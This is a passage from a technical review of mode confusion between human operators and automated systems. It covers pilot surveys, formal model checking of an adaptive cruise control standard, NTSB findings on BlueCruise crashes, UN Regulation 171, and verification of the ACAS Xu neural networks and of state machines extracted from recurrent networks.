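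Joris Field surveyed another 145 airline pilots, who averaged two mode confusions a year, according to Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*. Automated vertical navigation was the most common source. Both surveys depend on what pilots noticed and remembered. Most of the Toulouse pilots would not have reported the unwanted climb, so the true rates could be higher. They could also be lower, because pilots with a surprise to describe may have been more willing to take part.

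*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses the Dutch survey to compare two explanations. Parasuraman and Manzey propose that people come to trust automation too much and stop checking it. Rankin, Woltjer and Field propose that pilots keep fitting what they see to their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large. The difference matters for user models because searching for false beliefs will not help much if pilots have correct beliefs but are not checking the automation.

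| Question | Expected with too much trust | Expected with a failure of understanding | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust fall after the surprise? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change |
| Who discovered it? | An alerting system or colleague | The pilot | 89% discovered it themselves |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% cited a system malfunction |

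De Boer and Dekker concluded that all three results favoured a failure of understanding, but the results do not support that conclusion equally. Almost any answer about trust would fit a prediction of "not necessarily". The result on discovery excludes surprises that nobody discovered.

The result on causes depends on how the researchers interpreted "malfunction". Because aircraft systems are so reliable, they took most of these reports to mean that the pilot had misunderstood a working system. Without that interpretation, lack of knowledge and too much trust are about equally common. Pilots cited lack of knowledge in 19% of the surprises and too much trust in 21%. The paper gives 12% for too much trust, but that is a share of all 315 reasons rather than of the 180 surprises.

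The Toulouse experiment supports De Boer and Dekker's interpretation, since its pilots blamed a failure when the autopilot was working as designed. The survey therefore favours misunderstanding as the explanation, though less clearly than De Boer and Dekker suggest.

Rankin and colleagues' explanation implies that airlines should train pilots to cope with surprises as well as to avoid them. *Recovery from startle and surprise* reports a survey of 239 airline pilots about the Reset Method, a technique for coping with surprises. The pilots felt that it reduced stress and prepared them better, but some had not used it because they felt an urge to act quickly. The survey did not measure how well they recovered.

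### Noticing a change without understanding it

Some researchers object that a comparison of state machines misses much of what can go wrong between the display showing information and the pilot understanding it. Hourizi and Johnson, in *Designing To Support Awareness*, argue that people can be unaware of information that is in front of them. They divide awareness into four stages. The information has to be available, and the person has to perceive it, attend to it, and then work out what it means.

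In one experiment, 30 postgraduate students flew a simulated descent using a copy of the Airbus A320's autopilot controls. The autopilot changed course four times without a command, taking the aircraft away from the airport. One group of ten had the normal display. A second group saw the aircraft symbol pulse at each change. For the third, the symbol first moved slightly in the opposite direction, as a cartoon character leans back before running, which hinted at what the autopilot was about to do.

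| Warning | Changes reported, out of 40 | Changes corrected, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 2 |
| Pulsing symbol | 25 | 3 |
| Symbol that hints at the direction | 19 | 9 |

Students reported significantly more changes with either warning. The pulsing symbol attracted attention but hardly helped anyone correct the flight path. The hint seems to have helped more, but the difference in corrections was not statistically significant. Two of the ten students made seven of the nine corrections.

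The Toulouse conflicts show the same distinction. Most pilots did not notice the change in the unwanted climb, so a more prominent warning might have helped. In the interrupted descent, they noticed the change but did not understand it, so they needed an explanation.

This objection limits what a formal search can establish, but the search can still be useful. Hourizi and Johnson credit Rushby's approach with predicting failures where key information is not immediately available to the pilot. An analyst can also include missed signals in a model, as Pizziol and colleagues did, to find out where missing one would matter, though only an experiment can show how often people miss them.

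### What experience removes from a mental model

Another objection is that a user model based on a manual describes a pilot who has just finished training. If Javaux is right, experience later simplifies what that pilot knows.

Crow and colleagues, who included Javaux, applied the idea to the A320's original speed protection. To foresee the change to open climb, a pilot had to combine several facts while doing a routine task such as lowering the flaps. Few pilots experience that change, so Crow and colleagues left it out of their user model. The search then reproduced the known surprise.

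They described this result as predictable, and it was, because a user model that lacks a mode change must disagree with a machine that has it. The same rule would flag every rare automatic change in an autopilot, including many harmless ones. The search did not need a user model in this case, because a simple requirement that a descending aircraft should never enter open climb had already exposed the problem.

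Crow and colleagues proposed a more useful approach for the A340, for which experts had rated how important it was for pilots to know each condition for a mode change. They would run the search repeatedly, each time leaving out conditions rated below a different threshold. Designers could then see how much a pilot could forget before the user model conflicted with the autopilot.

Forgetting cannot explain everything, however, because the Toulouse pilots had practised the conflicts immediately before the test and had no time to simplify their knowledge through experience. Javaux's theory better fits an airline pilot who encounters a rare mode change years after training. Testing it directly would require comparing pilots' knowledge of common and rare mode changes at different times after training.

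### Modelling the task instead of the belief

Some researchers prefer to model what people do because nobody can observe a mental model. Another reason is that people may not think of an automated system as a set of states, as Rushby acknowledged in 2001. Some experiments suggest that they instead remember chains of actions for reaching particular goals.

Human factors engineers already use task models to describe work when they design procedures and training. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) presents a language for writing these models and a program that translates them for a model checker. A task model breaks an activity into smaller activities and finally into single actions. Conditions determine when an activity can start, when it can repeat and when it is complete. Nine operators in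 the language specify how the parts of an activity fit together, for example whether a person must do all of them in order or exactly one of them.

As an illustration, here is a task model for the remote control that returns to television mode after thirty seconds:

| Part of the task model | Content |
|---|---|
| Activity | Turn off the set-top box |
| Can start when | The box is on |
| Actions, in order | Press "box", then press "power" |
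| Complete when | The box is off |

In the task model, each activity or action is ready, executing or done. The model checker runs this model alongside the machine model and looks for a sequence in which the television switches on or off instead of the box. It would find that this happens when the viewer presses "box", gets distracted for thirty seconds and then presses "power". The viewer has followed the procedure exactly, and the analyst has assumed nothing about what the viewer believes.

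A viewer who selected the box earlier might also skip the first action. To find such problems, the analyst has to add mistakes to the task model, as Bolton's dissertation, *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling* (2010), does. With the first action missing, the search finds the original surprise as the viewer sees it, where they press "power" and the wrong device turns off.

Task models still depend on assumptions about people. Bolton and colleagues explain that a successful search proves the system is safe if its operators follow the modelled behaviour and the model represents the system accurately. A task model of the unwanted climb could pass the search if it included pilots checking the altimeter after levelling off and correcting any error, which most of the Toulouse pilots did not do. An analyst would have to include the missed check in the model to find the danger.

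A list of actions is also little help in repairing the design. In the interrupted descent, a task model could include a pilot who sees the problem and does nothing useful, but the designer would still need to know that the pilot thinks the autopilot has failed. Bolton and colleagues' language has variables for what a person perceives or thinks, so an analyst could add that belief to the task model.

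## Driver assistance: learned perception under hand-written modes

Unlike the Toulouse pilots, who trained before their test, drivers may start using comparable automation after reading part of the manual or none of it. Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and has to take over when the system fails.

In these cars, trained neural networks generally pick out lane lines and other vehicles in the camera image. In some newer systems, such as recent versions of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a network also chooses the car's path and speed. Engineers still write most of the rules for when the system can switch on, what overrides it and when it hands back control.

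Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), both work only when lane markings are visible on each side, the car is centred in its lane and the driver is looking at the road. Hands-free mode is also limited to certain highways. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the system switches to hands-required mode, an indirect mode change.

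Rules like these fit easily into a state machine, but their conditions can depend on perception. "Visible lane markings" means markings the car's software recognises, and a driver looking at worn paint can't tell whether the software recognises it too. So, as with altitude capture, even someone who has memorised the rules can't always predict the mode.

### Model checking a cruise control standard

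Two computer scientists at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill looked for mode confusion in a written standard, at a stage when a manufacturer would not yet have designed a display. They chose ISO 15622:2018, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which maintains either a set speed or a set distance from the car in front. Their model has seven modes:

| Mode | What the cruise control does |
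|---|---|
| Off | Nothing |
| Standby | Waits for the driver to start it |
| Speed control | Maintains the speed the driver has set |
| Following | Maintains a distance from the car in front |
| Hold | Keeps the car stopped behind a stopped car |
| Override | Gives way while the driver presses the accelerator |
| Error | Has detected a fault |

Each event in the model combines what the driver does with what happens around the car. Where the standard did not specify the next mode, the model includes every possibility. The modelled driver can see only one variable, the car's speed.

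*Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) distinguishes system ambiguities from interface ambiguities. With a system ambiguity, two manufacturers can follow the same specification and build cars that behave differently. With an interface ambiguity, the car does not effectively communicate its internal state to the driver.

To find both, they ran two copies of the cruise control side by side, the approach that would have let Joshi and colleagues compare arbitrary pairs of states in a model checker. Let *m* be the mode, *u* the driver's input, *e* the events around the car, *v* all the car's variables and *m*′ the next mode. The system is deterministic if this holds for any two copies:

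if *m*₁ = *m*₂ **and** *u*₁ = *u*₂ **and** *e*₁ = *e*₂ **and** *v*₁ = *v*₂, then *m*₁′ = *m*₂′

A violation of determinism is a system ambiguity. Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, a fuller account of the project, set out three more properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Consistent behaviour | The next mode depends only on the mode, the driver's input, events around the car and what the driver can see |
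| Operator authority | When the driver does something, the next mode depends only on the current mode and that input |
| Direct mode changes only | The mode stays the same unless the driver does something |

The researchers used the verification tool UCLID to find a violation, excluded it, and repeated the search until no violations remained. The resulting list of violations is complete for their model.

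In 2019 the researchers reported 23 transitions that violated determinism, which they traced to three major system ambiguities. Another count found 52 transitions that violated at least one of the interface properties. In the fuller account, the researchers traced 116 violations, 46 of them involving determinism, to seven ambiguities. Since 46 is twice 23, they may have counted differently. The ambiguities matter more than the totals because repairs would target them. The researchers proposed changes to the standard for four of the ambiguities and better displays for the other three.

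### Pressing cancel as the car in front slows

One of the system ambiguities arises when two events happen at once. The car is in speed control mode, and the driver presses the cancel button just as the car in front slows down. The standard does not specify which event takes priority, so two copies of the system can diverge:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Speed control | Speed control |
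| Driver | Presses cancel | Presses cancel |
| Car in front | Slows | Slows |
| Next mode | Standby | Following |

Both cars comply with the standard, but the driver now controls the speed in the first car, while in the second the cruise control is still running and will brake for the car in front.

Byrnes and Sturton doubted that any interface could make a nondeterministic system usable. This seems too pessimistic for a finished car, because its manufacturer will have picked one outcome, which the driver can learn and the display can show. The ambiguity is more likely to confuse someone who has learned the rule in one car and then rents another. Byrnes and Sturton proposed giving faults the highest priority, then the driver's inputs, then events around the car, so that pressing cancel would lead to standby unless there was a fault.

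The timer in hold mode makes the interface ambiguous. When the car stops behind another car, the cruise control enters hold mode and the timer starts. If the timer runs out before the car in front moves, the cruise control changes to standby. Two cars can be stopped in hold mode in the same traffic, and only one changes mode because its timer has run out. The timer violates consistent behaviour because the driver cannot see it, but it does not violate determinism, because its value is one of the car's variables. The remote control with its thirty-second timer has the same fault, and a signal when the mode changes would address the fault in both systems.

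### Which ambiguities could cause a crash

The 2019 work noted that some ambiguity is desirable, because a car that announced every internal change would give the driver too much information. The researchers therefore tried to identify which violations could be dangerous.

They modelled a driver who acts correctly for the mode they believe the car is in. A driver who believes the car is in following mode, for instance, does nothing when the car in front brakes. In the model, a confused driver always notices and corrects the mistake after 1.5 seconds. They combined each mismatch with eight traffic scenarios, in which the driver is going straight or changing lanes while the cars in front and behind speed up or slow down. A second tool, dReach, solved the equations of motion and searched for starting conditions that would lead to a crash.

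They called a violation dangerous if confusion made a crash possible from at least one starting condition that would otherwise have been safe. By this test, 62 of the 116 violations were dangerous.

A simplified calculation shows how little it takes. Suppose a driver believes the car is in following mode when it is in standby, and the car in front brakes at 4.33 metres per second squared, the maximum in the model. If the two cars start at the same speed and the driver's car does not slow by itself, the gap shrinks during the driver's delay by:

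½ × 4.33 × 1.5² ≈ 4.9 metres

The researchers set the initial gap at 4.5 metres, so the cars collide before the driver reacts. But at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car covers 4.5 metres in 0.15 seconds, and adaptive cruise control would normally leave far more room. "Dangerous" here means a crash is possible from some starting point, and the number 62 is a poor guide to how often crashes would happen.

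The model makes a much more generous assumption about the driver, who always notices the mistake within 1.5 seconds. It also assumes that the cruise control always receives the information that the car in front is slowing. In a real car, the perception software first has to recognise that there is a car in front.

### A stopped car on Interstate 10

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 pm, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode struck a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither the car nor its driver had braked or steered. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds.

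BlueCruise shows a different icon on the instrument panel for each of its two modes and monitors the driver's gaze with a camera. It warned the driver in this crash to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time with a visual message and a chime. He later told Ford that he did not recall any alerts. In the last five seconds, he spent a total of four seconds looking at the centre screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds each.

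The driver seems to have known which mode the car was in. He correctly told police at the scene that BlueCruise was engaged. Earlier in the trip, the system had twice changed from hands-free to hands-required mode and prompted him to hold the wheel, and each time it detected his hands within two seconds. The NTSB concluded that he understood the system's functions and limitations but relied on it too much.

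However, he could not have learned one important limitation from the owner's manual. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling faster than 65 mph, because the sensors might register a sign or an overpass as a stopped car, causing the car to brake for no reason. "Stationary" here means that the sensors have never detected the vehicle moving. The manual does warn that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system.

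The cruise control therefore has two hidden modes. It can brake for a stopped car below 65 mph but won't above that speed, and the icons show only whether driving is hands-free or hands-required. A careful reader of the manual might even expect the car to brake for a stopped car above 65 mph, because the manual states that automatic emergency braking, a separate system, detects stationary vehicles up to the car's maximum speed. The manual does warn that darkness can reduce performance.

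Nobody knows whether the driver expected the car to brake for the Honda, because he declined the NTSB's requests for an interview. He probably did not have mode confusion in Rushby's narrow sense. He may have been wrong about what the mode did, and he could have known that he had to supervise the car without knowing about the 65 mph rule. Even knowing the rule might not have saved anyone, since he was hardly looking at the road.

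Very little failed to work as designed:

| Component | What happened | As designed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Maintained speed towards a stationary car | Yes, above 65 mph |
| Automatic emergency braking | Did not activate | Ford would not expect it to in these conditions |
| Gaze monitoring | Rated the driver attentive in the last five seconds | Yes, a glance of 0.2 seconds at the road resets its timer |
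| BlueCruise data recorder | Recorded nothing about the crash | No, perhaps because it lost power |

Because the recording is missing, it is unclear whether the perception software failed to recognise the Honda or detected something that a hand-written rule then discarded. In Philadelphia about a week later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped car at 72 mph. The Mach-E's recorder worked this time, and its data show that the combined radar and camera system detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact, with too little confidence to trigger emergency braking.

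A confidence threshold makes it hard to tell whether such a system has met its specification. If the requirement is to brake when confidence is high, the system meets it even when it fails to recognise a car directly ahead. A new US standard instead bases its requirements on what is on the road. From September 2029, most new passenger vehicles will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, emergency braking will only have to activate. The NTSB estimated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph.

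### Do drivers know which mode they are in?

The San Antonio driver apparently did, but researchers have seen many drivers who did not. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) describes three on-road studies of the Tesla Model S. In 2017, the researcher Mica Endsley reported on six months of driving one herself, during which mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the one for the turn signals, so several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes.

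Banks and colleagues reported in 2018 that drivers frequently assumed the car was in one mode when it was in another, even though they were alert and motivated to stay in control. In a 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants believed the car was steering when it was controlling only its speed, or nothing at all. Often they realised this only when a researcher told them or the car did something unexpected. One 51-year-old man saw that the large blue icon for automatic steering was missing from the dashboard only after he noticed that he was having to steer.

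That car's display distinguished the two modes, so a formal comparison of modes and annunciations would have found no fault. None of the confusions in these studies led to a hazard.

The three studies are better evidence that mode confusion happens than of how often. Van der Ploeg and colleagues give no error rates for them, all three used the same model of car, and one had a single driver who was also the researcher. Measuring a rate is difficult because a driver who reacts slowly may be confused, tired or distracted. In 2020, Kurpiers and colleagues proposed combining a questionnaire about how the systems work with measurements of where people look and how they drive. This would help distinguish drivers who don't know the rules from those who have lost track of the mode.

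More recent studies have produced firmer numbers, but they measure how much drivers rely on the automation. In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey cited by the NTSB, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partial automation as fully self-driving. In a 2025 study of everyday driving with systems that required hands on the wheel, drivers received a first warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph.

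A driver who lets go of the wheel may know that the mode requires holding it, so these figures cannot show how many drivers are confused about the mode. The survey is more relevant to whether drivers understand what a mode does, and the large differences between manufacturers suggest that design or marketing affects their understanding.

### What UN Regulation 171 requires

The NTSB found no comprehensive US guidelines for designing partial automation safely. In countries that apply it, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets requirements for driver control assistance systems, which both steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. The regulation entered into force in September 2024.

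The regulation defines the modes explicitly. A system is off or on, and when on, it is either active or in stand-by. Stand-by is "passive" if nothing prevents the system from becoming active and "inactive" if something does, such as being outside the conditions the manufacturer designed it for.

The regulation requires manufacturers to implement strategies to ensure mode awareness and to provide an interface "designed not to cause mode confusion with other systems equipped on the vehicle". Its list of definitions includes neither term, so an approval authority has to decide what counts as a violation. Aviation's requirement for predictable cockpit equipment leaves a similar question open.

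Some of the more specific provisions would be easy to check formally, and others would not:

| Provision | Could a model checker test it? |
|---|---|
| The system switches on only after a deliberate action by the driver | Yes for the action, but not for whether it was deliberate |
| After the driver overrides the system by braking, speed control resumes only after a separate action | Yes |
| When the driver switches the system off, no other system automatically takes over continuous control | Yes, if the model includes the other systems |
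| When the system identifies that it has exceeded its limits, it enters stand-by and notifies the driver immediately | Yes, but not whether it identifies every such case |
| Messages are unambiguous and do not lead to confusion | Only with a model of what the driver knows and perceives |

Endsley's trouble with the lever shows why "deliberate" matters. She moved it on purpose but meant to signal a lane change, and a model checker would accept the movement as a valid command. To address this, the regulation separately requires controls that drivers can tell apart, for example by shape or spacing.

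A formal check could also reveal a gap in the required display. The system must show whether it is active or in stand-by, but the required information does not distinguish passive from inactive stand-by. A driver could therefore take the same action with the same status showing and activate the system on one occasion but not on another. The regulation requires an indication if a failure prevents activation, but faded lane markings could also prevent it. Manufacturers can show the difference voluntarily, and a comparison of the kind Degani and Heymann developed would identify where drivers need it.

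The regulation's wording depends on how far each requirement can be tested. A system "shall" meet some requirements in every relevant test. It "shall aim to" meet others, such as detecting its own limits, which may not always be achievable. It "shall be designed to" meet those that are hard to verify from performance, and for these the authority examines the design. The clause on mode confusion has wording similar to this last group, so a manufacturer could submit a formal analysis as evidence, although it would have to justify the model of the user in that analysis.

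The manufacturer has to document any limits that the system cannot detect and justify why the system is still safe. A rule such as "enter stand-by when the lane markings disappear" can be proved correct for every input from the perception software. If the software keeps reporting markings that are no longer there, the rule never applies. The system then stays active, and the driver sees it as active, even though the proof is sound.

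van der Ploeg and colleagues developed a procedure that an approval authority could use to look for mode confusion with the finished car and documents such as its manual. They based it on a safety standard known as SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality", which deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. They chose to analyse how mode confusion arises and left out the crashes it might lead to, because estimating that risk requires information about the traffic around the car. Byrnes and Sturton's eight scenarios are an early attempt at that missing step.

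The regulation also covers drivers who know the mode but stop watching the road. The system has to warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds. As in the Ford, a glance back of 0.2 seconds can count as looking at the road again, but manufacturers also need a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away. The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP is more exact and requires a system to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30. The San Antonio driver looked away for between 14 and 20 of his last 30 seconds.

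Manufacturers must provide free information about the modes and the transitions between them, but the regulation acknowledges that nobody can guarantee that drivers will read or understand it. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed rules that permit previously restricted features, according to the campaign group ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026). The 2024 text already anticipated manoeuvres that the car starts by itself and asked for three seconds' notice where possible, which would have covered two or three glances at the screen on the road to the San Antonio charging station.

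## Neural-network controllers and the safety monitors that override them

In most driver assistance systems, engineers write the rules for changing modes even when a neural network interprets the camera image. A learned controller's behaviour comes from training, so there are no written rules for an analyst to copy into a machine model. Wang and Pinto's reason for finding machines easier to model than people therefore largely doesn't apply to learned controllers.

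### What the analyses assume about the machine

The analyses of autopilots, the wheelchair and cruise control relied on properties that hand-written software usually has. A learned controller can lack any of them:

| Assumption | Example from an earlier analysis | With a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst knows the machine's states | Rushby could list every combination of pitch mode and arming setting | Fails if the controller's memory is a set of unlabelled numbers, but holds if engineers keep the modes outside the network |
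| The same event in the same state has the same effect | Each event in the MD-88 model led to one next state | Fails if the controller chooses at random among likely actions, but holds if it always takes the one with the best score |
| Someone can read the rules | The Bremen researchers found the rule about the wheels in the C++ code | Fails, because the network's weights are exact but contain no such rule |
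| The machine does not change after the analysis | The MD-88 proof covered one version of the autopilot | Fails if the developer retrains the network, but holds if the developer freezes it |

An analyst can handle random choices by including every possible outcome in the machine model, much as Rushby left extra behaviour in his. Retraining means repeating the analysis, because it can shift all of a controller's responses slightly. Hand-written software also changes after release, but an engineer can usually list the rules an update altered. Unlabelled states and unreadable rules are more serious problems, because they leave the analyst with no machine model to check.

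### ACAS Xu: explicit modes with learned boundaries

ACAS X is a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. ACAS Xa tells the pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu tells the remote pilots of unmanned aircraft to turn. The designers specified how undesirable various outcomes were, such as a near collision or an unnecessary alert, instead of writing rules for when to turn. A computer then calculated a score for every advisory in every encounter.

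The ACAS Xu tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older avionics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes replacing them with 45 neural networks that together need only about 3 megabytes. Researchers usually study networks that approximate an early prototype of the tables, not the finished standard.

Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine values). That network uses the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft to score the five advisories. The system then gives the pilot the best one.

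The previous advisory is therefore a mode. The same encounter can produce "weak left" in one mode and "clear of conflict" in another, and this dependence on the previous advisory helps keep the advice consistent from one second to the next. Engineers defined these modes, and the pilot knows the current one because it is the advisory they just received.

Training determined the boundaries between ACAS Xu's advisories. The change from "weak left" to "strong left" happens at a surface in five dimensions, whose shape depends on the weights of 300 artificial neurons, whereas the autopilot in the MD-88 model changed mode when the aircraft neared its target altitude.

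The tables were not readable either. A person can understand a penalty for reversing an advisory, but can't work out from the penalties where the system will reverse one. Compressing the tables into neural networks makes this worse by adding errors. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two simplified, open-source systems inspired by ACAS X. Their networks gave the same advisory as the tables 94.9% of the time in the vertical system and 97.9% in the horizontal one.

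### What verification has proved about the networks

Early work on verifying these networks checked one advisory at a time. One property, for example, requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Researchers wrote ten such properties, and some of the original checks took days or never finished. The properties are still a standard test of verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) applied four of them to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

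A network can satisfy all ten properties and still guide an aircraft into a collision over the following minute. Julian and Kochenderfer called such properties sanity checks and set out to prove that their own systems would never allow a near collision, which they defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

For the vertical system, they divided all possible encounters into 653,600 small cells. A verification tool found every advisory that the networks could give anywhere in each cell, and they treated each of those advisories as possible throughout the cell. This adds behaviour that the real system may lack, but as in Rushby's model, the extra behaviour can only cause false alarms. They calculated which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The search reached no near collisions, so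 the vertical system was safe under their assumptions. They also proved the horizontal system safe for two aircraft at fixed speeds.

The 45 networks based on the ACAS Xu prototype did less well. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) considered the whole range of speeds the networks were trained for. They rounded the inputs to a grid, so the proof only required running the networks on a finite number of inputs. They worked backwards from every possible near collision to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead to it.

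The search assumed conditions as favourable as possible, with perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight, and a pilot who follows every advisory exactly and at once. It still usually found an encounter that ended in a near collision within a minute. The original networks, without rounding, failed in the same encounters. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder coming from behind when the system turned it back into that path.

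Such cases are easy to miss in testing. When Bak and Tran ran 1.5 million random simulations of aircraft at the same altitude, an average of only 17 ended in a near collision. They proved the rounded version safe when the controlled aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 590 to 710 knots). They again found a near collision with the original networks at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

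### What the proofs assume about the pilot

Proving that no near collision can happen requires a model of the pilot as well as the networks. In the vertical system, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that a pilot told to climb would accelerate upwards at 12.2 feet per second squared. The proof still worked if the pilot's acceleration differed from this by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6. It also depended on the pilot responding immediately.

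When they allowed the pilot up to three seconds to respond, near collisions became reachable. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes how this can happen:

| Position of the pilot's aircraft | Current advisory | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly below the intruder | Descend | Climbs, not yet having responded |
| Now above the intruder | Climb | Follows the earlier advisory to descend |
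| Below the intruder again | Descend | Follows the earlier advisory to climb |

The cycle can continue until the aircraft nearly collide. The vertical system's mode records the advisory it issued, which may differ from the one the pilot is following. Its networks also receive the aircraft's vertical speed, but these inputs do not show whether a climbing pilot is following an advisory or has yet to respond to a new one. This resembles mode confusion with the roles reversed, because the machine responds to outdated information about the pilot.

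The researchers fixed this with a hand-written rule that lets the system reverse its advice only once. The search then found no near collisions, even with the three-second delay. But the rule also adds a mode. After one reversal, the system keeps its current advice in situations where it would previously have reversed. A pilot who missed the first reversal would not know that the rule now applied.

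Retraining a network can make a pilot's experience outdated. The proof for the horizontal system failed if the aircraft's turn rates varied even slightly from the assumed values. Julian and Kochenderfer reduced the penalty for alerting and trained new networks, which tolerated more variation but alerted more often. A pilot familiar with the old networks would receive advisories in encounters that used to produce none, even though the names and number of modes were the same.

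### What a pilot could predict

Knowing the current mode does not let a pilot predict the next advisory. In one of Bak and Tran's encounters, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before a near collision. The intruder was crossing the line directly behind the aircraft, so its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although it would hardly have moved on a pilot's traffic display. Bak and Tran suspected that this jump in the network's input caused the near collision.

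The proofs assume that pilots always follow advisories, in which case pilots may not need to predict them. But pilots may hesitate when an advisory looks wrong, and a three-second delay was enough to undermine the vertical proof. A pilot who sees an intruder approaching from behind might well refuse to turn back into its path. In this prototype, refusing could be right, so training pilots to obey every advisory would not solve the problem.

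A pilot could instead learn about the system's critical states, the situations in which the choice of action matters most. Because the networks score every advisory, an analyst could find these states by looking for encounters where one advisory scores much better than the others. Pilots would then have a manageable set of examples, but the scores used to choose them come from the same networks that may be wrong.

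The reachability method can narrow the set more strictly. Julian and Kochenderfer used it to find how long their horizontal system could ignore an intruder and still avoid a near collision. They could prove safety if the system began advising while the aircraft could still fly straight for 24 seconds without coming within 2,000 feet of the intruder. With only 20 seconds, the search reached a near collision. Under the model's assumptions, advisories before the 24-second point therefore don't affect safety, and a summary for pilots could leave them out. Pilots would still have to learn what the system does in the last 24 seconds, when the learned boundaries matter most.

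### Extracting a state machine from a network

ACAS Xu's networks have no memory of their own, since engineers store the previous advisory outside them. A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers that it updates at each step. These numbers can act as unlabelled modes, so an analyst who wants to compare such a controller with a user model has to extract a state machine from it.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses automata learning, as Combéfis did for user models, but with the network as the teacher.

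The difficult step is checking the state machine that the learner proposes, because the network's memory can take a vast number of values. The researchers divided those values into a few regions and treated each region as one state. When this rough model and the proposed state machine gave different results for a sequence, they ran that sequence through the network. If the proposed machine was wrong, they gave the learner the sequence as a counterexample. If the rough model was wrong, they split one of its regions and continued checking.

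The tests used networks trained to recognise simple artificial languages, each of which a ten-state machine could describe. The extracted machines agreed with the networks on more than 99% of test sequences, including sequences 1,000 symbols long. However, agreement between the proposal and the rough model does not prove that either matches the network.

The method worked much less well on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. This network had made no mistakes on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, but the search soon found errors that ordinary testing had missed, such as accepting "25.net". The learner proposed a machine with 134 states whose answers were hardly better than chance, then ran out of time, so the analyst was left without a usable model.

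Other researchers changed the network to make its memory discrete. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) inserts a layer that compresses the memory into a short code, then converts the result into a state machine and minimises it. The method produced state machines for six Atari games and could show when a controller made little use of its memory. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) describes a version whose code units each take the value −1, 0 or 1. Each added unit triples the number of possible states, so ten units allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

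In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) avoid this growth by letting the analyst choose the number of memory states in advance. They train a recurrent network on a task in which it sees only part of the situation, then train a second network, with only a few memory states, to imitate it. They turn the second network into a table and use a model checker to calculate exactly how well that table performs.

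Extracted controllers with three memory states usually scored almost as well as the networks. Their chance of success was 58% in a drone task, compared with 61% for the network, and 99% in an interception task, compared with 100%. The gap was larger in some tasks where one controller had to work in many environments. In one of these, it grew as the network improved, because the small memory could not represent what the network had learned.

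These scores do not measure how often the two controllers choose the same action. Two controllers can score equally well while acting differently, and someone who expects the behavior of one will be surprised by the other. If the extracted controller serves only as a description of the network, the analyst could miss a surprise wherever the two differ.

The developer can avoid this by installing the extracted controller in place of the network. The analyst then has an exact model of the machine, and extraction errors reduce performance without making the model wrong. Hudák and colleagues extract their controllers for this purpose, because they can verify the performance of a finite controller but not of the network. The extracted controller can still be hard to understand. One of their tasks has about 158,000 possible observations, so a table for three memory states could have about 474,000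 entries, each of which can specify random choices.

### Proving that the extracted machine is correct

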